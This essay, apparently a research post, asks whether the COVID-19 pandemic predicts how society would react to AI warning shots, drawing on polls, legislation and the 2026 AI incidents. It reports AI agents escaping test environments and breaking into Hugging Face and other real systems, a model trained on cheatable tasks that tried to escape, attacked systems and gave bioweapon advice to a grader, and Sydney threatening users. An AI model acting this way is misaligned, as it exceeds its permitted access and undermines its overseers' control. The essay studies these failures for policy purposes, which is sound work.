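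Yudkowsky has used vaccine refusal as a sign of how people might respond to an AI disaster. He called it "a pretty gloomy fact" that about half of Americans no longer wanted vaccines after what he described as a synthetic pathogen disaster. The word "synthetic" implies that the virus came from a laboratory, which nobody has established. The figure is also misleading, because about 81 per cent of Americans had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. Most people declined the later doses, and fewer than a quarter of adults got the 2024–25 version.

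Parents mostly still vaccinate their children against other diseases. The share of American kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.5 per cent in 2024–25. Even this small decline matters, because one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Between 92 and 94 per cent of people (1 − 1/12 to 1 − 1/18) must therefore be immune to keep the reproduction number below 1. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992.

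Views on vaccination have changed more than behaviour. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell from 52 per cent in 2019 to 26 per cent in 2024, while the share of Democrats barely changed.

This distrust partly predates the pandemic. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Goudarzi, 2023), the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez said that the American anti-vaccine movement began in earnest about 20 years earlier, with false claims that vaccines cause autism. He thought it had since become much more adversarial, and he feared that versions of it spreading abroad could destabilize vaccination worldwide. This is his opinion, but it fits the other evidence. The movement already had leaders and followers when the pandemic began, and was ready to explain the pandemic to people who were angry about it.

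### Whether an AI disaster would use up trust

Kokotajlo had assumed that once society's incompetence was obvious, people would agree on a remedy. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that most people do agree the pandemic was handled badly, but they disagree about which parts. People who think the government locked down too late want stronger health agencies, and those who think it should never have locked down want weaker ones, so the lessons they drew cancel out.

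This suggests that an AI disaster may reduce trust as well as create the will to act. After a serious accident, officials would have to make quick decisions on poor evidence, and some would be wrong. Opponents would remember the mistakes, and fewer people would believe the same experts when they warned of something worse. Dai's prediction that AI risk would become politicized is consistent with this.

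People might not agree that AI had caused a disaster. One campaigner imagined an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Each hospital first reports its own deaths and blames a power cut or a faulty software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people already believe a different explanation.

The best evidence against this inference comes from outside the United States. The Wellcome Global Monitor surveyed people in 113 countries during the first year of the pandemic and found that the share who trusted scientists "a lot" had risen by nine percentage points since 2018. A later survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, led by Viktoria Cologna and Niels Mede, found moderately high trust in scientists and no country where it was low overall. In the United States, the Pew Research Center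 found that confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in 2023, still a large majority, and then recovered slightly. A disaster evidently does not have to destroy trust, but the pandemic damaged it most in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Trust may depend on how well institutions perform. Ord had a very high opinion of WHO and the CDC before the pandemic and a lower one afterward, because he thought they had done badly. New Zealand's government did well and won an outright majority in October 2020. Even there, protesters against vaccine mandates camped outside parliament for more than three weeks in early 2022, so good performance seems to delay polarization more than prevent it.

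Lockdowns and vaccination required millions of people to do something unpleasant because an official told them to, whereas restrictions on the most powerful AI systems would mainly bind a few companies. A public that distrusted those companies might demand such restrictions, much as suspicion of scientists helped bring about the American restrictions on gain-of-function research. AI was also not yet a partisan issue in 2025, when Pew found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use.

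This is a good reply, but the Pandemic Agreement shows its limits. The agreement places duties on governments, and under its explicit terms WHO cannot order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. Opponents in several countries campaigned against it anyway, claiming it would give WHO those powers. An AI treaty could face the same kind of campaign, especially if companies with a lot to lose paid for it.

Ord responded by favouring pandemic defences that require little of the public. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light protect people in a building whether or not they trust the CDC. Genetic sequencing of waste water could reveal a new virus before anyone has symptoms. But somebody still has to pay for these measures before the next outbreak.

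## The reaction to the AI incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people who used the pandemic to forecast how society would respond to AI had no comparable reaction to AI to check their forecasts against. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was disclosed on 21 July, and OpenAI (2026) described it in a technical report in August. After the disclosure, Anthropic, another leading AI developer, searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had got into real computer systems without permission.

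Soares expected governments to do very little after a warning shot. Martin expected them to act forcefully, but only once the danger was visibly close. Dai expected AI risk to become politicized.

### Comparisons with February 2020

By then the pandemic comparison had spread well beyond people who work on AI risk. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that talk of an AI bubble reminded him of early 2020, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although anyone who extended the curve of cases could see it coming. He thought commentators were repeating the mistake by judging AI on its current errors instead of its rate of improvement. He expected AI models to be able to work unaided for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

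A common reply was that exponential growth always ends, as it does in epidemics. If 1,000 people have a virus and the number doubles every four days, everyone on Earth would have caught it after 23 doublings, or about three months. By late 2021, COVID-19 had infected less than half the world. Extending the curve gave good forecasts for a few weeks in early 2020, then ones that were far too high, mainly because people reduced contact with each other. Progress in AI could also slow for lack of money or electricity, or because people decide to slow it, but Schrittwieser's argument required the trend to hold for only another year or so.

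Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, reached a much larger audience in February 2026 with *Something Big Is Happening*, which was viewed tens of millions of times on X. He reminded readers that in February 2020 a few people were worrying about a virus overseas while everyone else carried on as normal. He thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He wrote mainly about office work, and advised readers to use the best AI tools every day and save money. This advice is similar to buying masks early, which may help the buyer but doesn't stop the epidemic.

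Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the essay "weaponized hype" and complained that Shumer gave no data for his claim that AI could write complex software without errors. Jeremy Kahn, an editor at Fortune, argued that programming is a poor guide to other jobs because a computer can quickly check whether code works, while nobody can test a legal brief or a medical opinion that way. These are good objections to Shumer's forecast about jobs. They apply less to worries about AI systems that attack computers, because success there is also easy to check.

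February 2020 stands out because the worried minority turned out to be right, which weakens the comparison in both essays. A false alarm also begins with a few worried people whom everyone else ignores, so being ignored is not evidence of being right. Schrittwieser at least offered a trend that others could check.

Americans were also aware of AI in February 2026. That month, 63 per cent said it was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

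But few people treated the danger as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the weeks before the incident. About 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI. The years before the pandemic are therefore a closer match than February 2020, because in those years people would have agreed that a pandemic was a serious danger but would not have based their vote on it.

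### Four months of responses

The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Almost all of the responses are American, because the companies are.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Response | Binding? | Did the incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 30 July | 9 at most | OpenAI pauses some training | No, its own decision | Yes |
| 23 July | 2 | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it becomes law | They presented it as a response |
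| 28 July | 7 | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | No | Unclear |
| 7 August | 17 | OpenAI delays its Astra model | No, its own decision | Mostly a separate cause |
| By 31 August | 41 at most | Anthropic pauses some tests and training | No, its own decision | Yes, with its own incidents |
| 10 September | 51 | News emerges of a bipartisan Senate safety bill | Only if it becomes law | Largely a separate cause |
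| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign a White House accord | No | Partly, at most |
| 30 September | 71 | An official confirms a federal inquiry | It can compel evidence but sets no rules | No, it began earlier |
| 19 November | 121 | House members form an AI safety caucus | No | Yes, among other reasons |

### What the companies changed

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), once the company knew what had happened, it immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back a larger training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*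 (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to protect itself. As a precaution, OpenAI introduced new monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

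The incident explains only part of this slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI delayed Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in, saying it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February. No law required either company to stop, and none set conditions for starting again.

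OpenAI and Anthropic had both missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI had failed to notice or act on several cases of models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In a letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress pointed out that the company's earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

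Anthropic's search through old test records is an encouraging example of one company learning from another's accident. Britain, by contrast, had years to apply what South Korea learned from MERS and did not finish a paper on it. But such a search takes little effort, and Anthropic only had to look for a failure very similar to OpenAI's.

Anthropic paused cyber tests by outside organizations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Most of this work had resumed by the time it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. Much of the work it described there predated the incidents. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it had stopped changes to its training environments for roughly a month to repair them. It admitted that these efforts had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside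 partners, the source of its July incidents. Like the British officials who planned for influenza before COVID-19, the company had prepared for a danger related to the one it faced.

How quickly developers closed the gaps matters less than whether they can apply these lessons to different failures. OpenAI based a test on the break-in, giving models very hard tasks and the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the work. With the usual safeguards off, an earlier model tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but on a failure that OpenAI already knew about, and Astra may have recognized the kind of situation that had just made headlines.

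To look for a more general cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated to get a high score. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model had misbehaved less before this training. If the result holds up, developers could prevent several kinds of failure by removing opportunities to cheat during training, much as Shah had hoped they would learn from weaker systems. However, the company was studying its own models in simulations, and it said that cheating was not the only cause of the incidents.

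Outside scrutiny was limited. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the break-in, and they published 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the missed warnings from earlier weeks, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of them. In the Covid inquiry, by contrast, Hallett could compel witnesses to give evidence and traced Britain's failures back to 2003.

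### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to help create ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

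The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but it was about AI that automates AI research, rather than agents escaping from tests. Collecting so many signatures across rival companies takes time, so the organizers may well have started before 21 July. Even if the incident did not prompt the letter, it probably brought it more attention.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI also placed the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future" in its response, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. South Korea's experience in the pandemic is a reason to take even this modest request seriously. The country could approve tests quickly in 2020 because it already had an emergency procedure.

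A public letter can also change what people know about each other. Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, an employee who worries about AI can now see that more than a thousand colleagues want a way to slow it. The letter therefore partly served as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said was missing, although mainly inside the industry.

### What Washington did

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the incident. The bill would require developers of the largest systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

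The bill might not apply to the incident it responds to. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The bill's sponsors had probably drafted most of the text before they knew about the break-in, which fits the theory that politicians in a crisis turn to whatever policy is already available. In late November the bill was still in committee.

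Senators from both parties were working on a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned over his fears about AI, according to a Semafor report cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). This single resignation seems to have moved these senators more than the break-in had. An insider's resignation is easier to understand than a failed security test, and Coxon's colleagues had already drawn attention to the subject.

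The executive branch imposed no new limits. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on self-regulation, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to stronger internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

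Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This figure is hard to compare with the 6 per cent in Jain's poll, because voters could call many things a major factor, whereas Jain's respondents could name only two issues.

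Data centres also raise concerns unrelated to dangerous AI. Voters approved dozens of local measures to restrict them. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, and warns against reading them as support for a ban on superintelligence.

On 19 November, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, citing the July break-in and Anthropic's incidents. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans. The caucus plans to bring experts together after an AI incident and brief Congress on what happened, but it can't order companies to do anything. Democratic committee leaders have separately asked, but not required, five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress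 within 48 hours.

Binding rules could still follow in 2027. The Democratic majority in the new Senate will have 56 members, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a Trump veto of a safety bill would take two-thirds of each house, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat agreed. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects hearings and investigations to come first, and considers children's online safety measures and limits on chip exports the most likely to become law.

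A scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and China strengthened the push for chip limits in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The first significant AI law after the July incident may therefore have little to do with that incident.

### Public opinion before and after July

Several polls asked Americans whether AI was developing too fast, and the figures below are the percentages who said yes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the September poll, which AP-NORC conducted. YouGov (2026) ran three of the others.

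| Source | Dates in 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63 | – | – |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71 | 77 | 68 |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65 | 71 | 66 |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63 | 68 | 56 |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 64 | 76 | 54 |

The best comparison is between YouGov's polls of early June and late July. The fall from 65 to 63 per cent is well within the margin of error, so the disclosure had no visible effect on this question within a week. YouGov's higher figure from early May probably reflects the wording, since the three reported answers add up to 100 per cent and "not sure" was apparently not an option. AP-NORC's September poll also left almost no room for "not sure", yet its figure was lower.

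These polls measure views on AI's speed, so people who already thought it was moving too fast could have become more worried without changing their answer. Polls on emotions show some change. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. But those surveys were almost two years apart, and the Quinnipiac poll had found opinion of AI worsening well before July.

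The parties seem to have moved apart a little. In YouGov's polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from five points to 12, but each poll included only about 500 people from each party, so sampling error alone could produce a change that large. AP-NORC's gap of 22 points is harder to attribute to sampling error, but it comes from a different pollster using a different question. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey, found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship. Most respondents wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it.

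### How the forecasts did

The incidents damaged computer systems rather than killing people, so they are a much weaker test than COVID-19 was, and the mild response to them does not show how governments would respond to a deadly incident. But events that killed nobody in the United States led to the 2014 pause in virus research funding and the bird flu spending of 2005. The lack of deaths therefore only partly explains why there are no binding rules.

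The forecast of complete indifference is the easiest to reject, because OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work and members of Congress introduced a bill within two days. Soares made the narrower prediction that governments would not restrain AI after a warning shot. Four months later, the federal government still had not done so, but major laws normally take years, so it is too early to count this as a success for him. He also expected more from companies than from governments, which the record supports.

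The late, strong reaction appeared mostly inside the companies. They overlooked early signs, then acted forcefully once the failure was undeniable and on their own computers. Altman's remark about feeling the breach "viscerally" helps explain why. Nobody else had much reason to feel personally threatened, and governments did not impose anything like a lockdown. Britain locked down 60 days after the closure of Wuhan, whereas even the voluntary accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. However, British ministers were watching deaths double every few days, and American officials had no similar count to watch.

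The company pauses also resemble the loop in which people relaxed once infections fell, but the companies made changes that could last longer than the fear that led to them. OpenAI restarted its large training run after adding new security requirements, and Anthropic required its outside testers to adopt stricter practices. Whether the changes last will depend largely on the companies, because competitors that skip such precautions can train faster and no regulator can stop them.

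Dai's forecast of politicization has partly come true among politicians. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears giving China an advantage, and that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bipartisan bill on advanced AI in November and might have to proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

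The public has not divided over AI as it did over COVID-19. Republicans lost trust in the CDC within months in 2020. In September 2026, roughly eight in ten Americans, with similar shares in both parties, still wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. But nobody had yet asked the public to give up anything. Opinion on the virus split after governments had closed schools and ordered people to wear masks, and restrictions on AI could also be a burden if they took away tools that people use at work.

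## Whether the pandemic is a fair reference case

Krakovna and Dai already doubted institutions before the pandemic, so the institutional failures during it changed their views of AI risk only slightly. Someone who had trusted governments more could agree with them about everything that happened and become far more worried. How much people's views change also depends on how closely they think the pandemic resembles AI.

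### How much one case can show

Suppose that institutions would handle warnings about AI either well or badly. The odds that they would handle them well are the probability of "well" divided by the probability of "badly". A probability of 50 per cent therefore means odds of 1, and 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, gives the effect of a new observation on the odds:

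posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are someone's odds before and after observing a poor response to COVID-19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that response if institutions would handle AI well, divided by its probability if they would handle AI badly.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a poor response to COVID-19 had a probability of 0.5 if institutions would handle AI warnings well and 0.8 if they would not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that institutions would handle AI warnings well should fall to about 38 per cent, and someone who was 20 per cent confident should fall to about 14 per cent. They agree about the strength of the evidence, but the first person's confidence falls by about twelve percentage points and the second's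 by about six.

People can also disagree about the ratio. Someone might think that a health ministry's failure with a virus is weak evidence of how other officials would deal with AI companies, and so choose probabilities that are much closer together, such as 0.65 and 0.75. The ratio is then 0.87, and a starting probability of 50 per cent falls only to about 46 per cent.

A large change of mind about institutions also need not mean a large change of mind about AI risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent if institutions respond well and 30 per cent if they respond badly. Lowering the chance that they respond well from 50 to 38 per cent then raises the total risk from 17.5 to 20.5 per cent. Krakovna's "minor update" would therefore be reasonable even for someone who had trusted governments.

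The evidence matters more to people whose optimism depends on society reacting. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post written after the Hugging Face break-in, gives this expectation as one of two big reasons the writer had thought extinction unlikely. The writer expected that once the danger became real, politicians and the public would be jolted into action and crush the companies. The writer still believed this in September 2026, but also thought that society was mostly not waking up.

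Strong evidence can also leave a sceptic's conclusion almost unchanged. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study from the psychologist Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics would have changed their minds most if an evaluation group had discovered an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. This would have raised their estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1 to 1 per cent. They would still have thought doom very unlikely, even after a tenfold increase in the odds, which is far larger than any in the pandemic example.

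The response to the pandemic was better in some respects than in others, but the calculation treats it as a single "poor response". Writing about intelligence failures, Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the outcomes of warnings lie on a spectrum between complete success and complete failure, and that they vary in several respects at once. In Britain, scientists noticed the danger in January 2020, ministers acted late, and the vaccine buyers did very well.

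The successes count as evidence too. If the probability of fast vaccines was 0.5 where institutions would handle AI well and 0.35 where they would not, the likelihood ratio is 1.43. Multiplying this by 0.625 gives 0.89, so the two episodes together would lower a 50 per cent probability that institutions would handle AI well only to 47 per cent. Multiplying assumes that the episodes are independent given how institutions would handle AI, which is doubtful because the same governments were involved in both. The responses of nearly 200 countries are not independent tests either, because the countries faced one virus in the same few weeks and copied each other.

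Adding other outbreaks and accidents would help more. James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem examined 21 biosecurity events and found that people usually recognized the warnings but rarely turned them into binding rules. They wrote their paper for a hackathon, so it is a rough first look, but the result suggests the weak reforms after COVID-19 were not unusual.

### How AI incidents differ from an outbreak

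| | COVID-19 | AI incidents | Likely effect on the response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cases doubled every few days, and governments had weeks | Years of warning in a gradual takeoff, perhaps days in a fast one | Better if gradual, much worse if fast |
| Visibility of harm | Daily counts of cases and deaths | No such count, and often only the developer sees the failure | Worse |
| Clear cause | Scientists identified the virus within two weeks, but still dispute its origin | The model, its developer, its user or ordinary software could be at fault | Worse |
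| Profit from continuing | Nobody sold the virus, though restrictions ruined many businesses | Companies and investors earn more from more capable systems | Worse |
| Danger to decision-makers | They could catch the virus themselves | Incidents so far have threatened few of them, but extinction would include them | Worse now, better if they come to believe in the larger danger |
| Possibility of prevention | New viruses will keep emerging from animals | Nobody has to build a dangerous system | Better in principle |

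Identifying causes is likely to be a serious problem. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a disease outbreak or a nuclear accident. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Psychological harm might build up slowly among vulnerable users. A model might copy part of itself to an outside computer and do nothing further, leaving officials unsure whether they have an emergency.

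A company that earns billions from AI will defend it against restrictions harder than anyone defended the virus. But a government that wants to slow AI has only a few such companies to control.

Leaders who were personally at risk from COVID-19 in 2020 were slower to act than might be expected, waiting until the danger was close. Trump was 73 when he said that American cases would soon be close to zero, and people his age were far more likely to die of the disease than the young. Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April, two weeks after ordering the lockdown.

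Prevention is the difference that most favours AI, and Shah relied on it in objecting to Krakovna's comparison. The most advanced AI requires specialized chips, a lot of electricity and skilled engineers, so governments could stop its development if enough of them agreed. But a single country that continued could undo the agreement, and governments have a much weaker record on such agreements than on vaccines.

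Most of these differences make AI the harder problem, which favours Soares's argument from easy tasks to hard ones. But the more AI simply differs from the pandemic, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1, and the weaker the pandemic is as evidence in either direction. Soares's argument holds without qualification only if the second task is harder in every respect that matters, and AI may allow more time and better prevention.

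### Whether COVID-19 met the conditions for a warning shot

The 2026 post in favor of halting frontier AI lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot but doesn't apply them to the pandemic one by one. Applying each condition to COVID-19, as a possible warning about a worse pandemic, helps to identify what went wrong.

The pandemic was a real event, and it was a timely warning, since governments have had years to prepare and no worse pandemic has followed. It was also sudden, at least in March 2020, but then lasted about three years, long enough for people to get used to it.

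The pandemic was visceral, but most people directly experienced closed schools and empty streets, while the sick died in hospitals and care homes that visitors could not enter. The same post compares two kinds of cyberattack, which show that people remember a disruption to their own lives better than a technically impressive attack. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol.

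COVID-19 shocked the public, but specialists had predicted something like it for years and had little reason to change their minds. This is probably the best combination, because the public needs persuading and the specialists write the policies.

The pandemic first falls short as a reference case on attribution. Everyone could blame a virus, which is enough to justify better ventilation or a larger stockpile. But a ban on risky experiments is easier to pass if people know that an experiment caused the disaster, and the origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled.

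The pandemic is least comparable to the AI case on backlash, which the post defines as hostility to further AI development. Much of the hostility during the pandemic was directed at lockdowns, vaccines and the agencies that recommended them, and only some at research that might start another outbreak. People turned against the response because it was what they had experienced directly.

Detailed preparedness plans with budgets were ready by September 2021, but restricting gain-of-function research had few organized advocates until later.

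According to the post, an outbreak caused with the help of AI would probably fail to meet the same two conditions. Investigators might find no trace of AI in the pathogen. The company whose model was used would need to have kept the conversations, recognized them among millions of others and told the authorities. Meanwhile, researchers would use AI to design treatments, and people might reasonably conclude that the world needed more AI.

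The eight conditions all help, but not all of them are necessary. If they were, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 17 per cent (0.8⁸), which is too pessimistic. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, which AI Impacts includes in its collection, harmed nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops. Yet opposition to those crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, with mad cow disease also contributing. The ozone hole led to a treaty although nobody could see or feel it.

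### Nuclear weapons as an alternative

Another writer argued in 2026 that disasters like these are the wrong comparison. With most dangers, politicians could wait for a catastrophe before acting because their own lives were not at stake. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller one first. Once politicians understand this, the writer argued, they will treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. On this view, nuclear weapons are the better reference case, because governments recognized how destructive they would be before anyone had detonated one.

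The history of the atomic bomb supports the claim that governments can act on a forecast. Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The American government started slowly, with $6,000 for research, but by 1942 it had a full programme to build the bomb, before any city had been destroyed by one.

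But the government responded to the forecast by building the weapon, largely because it feared Germany would do so. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs banned first. They never agreed, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. If AI follows this precedent, leaders will take it very seriously and race to get it.

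The argument also depends on politicians realizing that they are in danger. In Jain's poll, most voters who expected AI to cause extinction did not treat it as a leading issue, so believing in a danger is not enough to make people act. One reader of the post objected that people mostly change such beliefs after something visceral, but thought that a convincing fictional scenario might be enough.

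Physicists could also calculate roughly what a nuclear bomb would do, whereas AI researchers disagree enormously about whether AI could cause extinction and how. A leader who receives contradictory advice can choose whichever advice is more comfortable. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, calls the comparison between AI and the immediate effects of nuclear weapons misleadingly simple. It warns that equating the two risks encourages the same all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

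The writer also gave two good reasons to think that society could act on AI without a warning shot. Concern about AI had been growing for more than 15 years without a catastrophe, and especially fast in 2026. Job losses might also create the political will to stop AI before any system escaped control. Both reasons would hold even if the comparison with nuclear weapons failed.

### Whether people would recognize a warning shot

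In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen objects to the concept of a warning shot, which he calls "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event a disaster if it does serious damage, and half of them will say the danger was overblown if it does none. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

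Branwen's example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it threatened some of its users. Because Sydney could not carry out its threats, people found them funny, and they wrote songs and shared jokes about the chatbot. Microsoft treated its behaviour as a fault to patch. He compares these reactions to the way adults laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill one of them. They laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about AI.

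He connects this with the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to small failures because nothing terrible follows. Investigators of a plane crash or a factory explosion usually find many earlier warnings. At the time, people took each one as evidence that the system could survive a fault. *Will there be warning shots?* similarly predicts that when an AI system's attempt to escape from its developers is only slightly more competent than earlier ones, it will not be news.

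This describes Britain's complacency after swine flu better than the reaction to COVID-19. In Branwen's terms, COVID-19 was a disaster, not a near miss, so the weak reforms that followed need a different explanation.

His charge of circularity is fair against definitions that require the warning to succeed. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* counts an event as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. Christiano made a related complaint in a reply to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, writing that under Kokotajlo's definition there would probably never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The charge doesn't apply to the looser definition, which an event can meet without changing anything.

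A more practical answer is to decide in advance what will count as a warning. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives an everyday example. Its author knew their habits were unhealthy but changed them only when a routine blood test showed a high level of fat. The test worked partly because doctors had already decided which levels were too high. If the author could have chosen the limit after seeing the result, the result would have been easier to explain away.

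Some AI developers have adopted "if-then commitments" on this principle. The developers name a dangerous ability that a model might have and the precautions they will take if it does. As *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains, this fixes who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when. To show the danger of relying on prediction, the paper cites Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi likewise calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, because he thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough.

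Triggers can also catch a series of small failures. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) looks at rules from other fields that deal with near misses and with danger that has not yet caused harm. The European Union's rules for computer failures at financial firms, for example, add together incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from patching 20 escapes one at a time and reporting none of them as serious.

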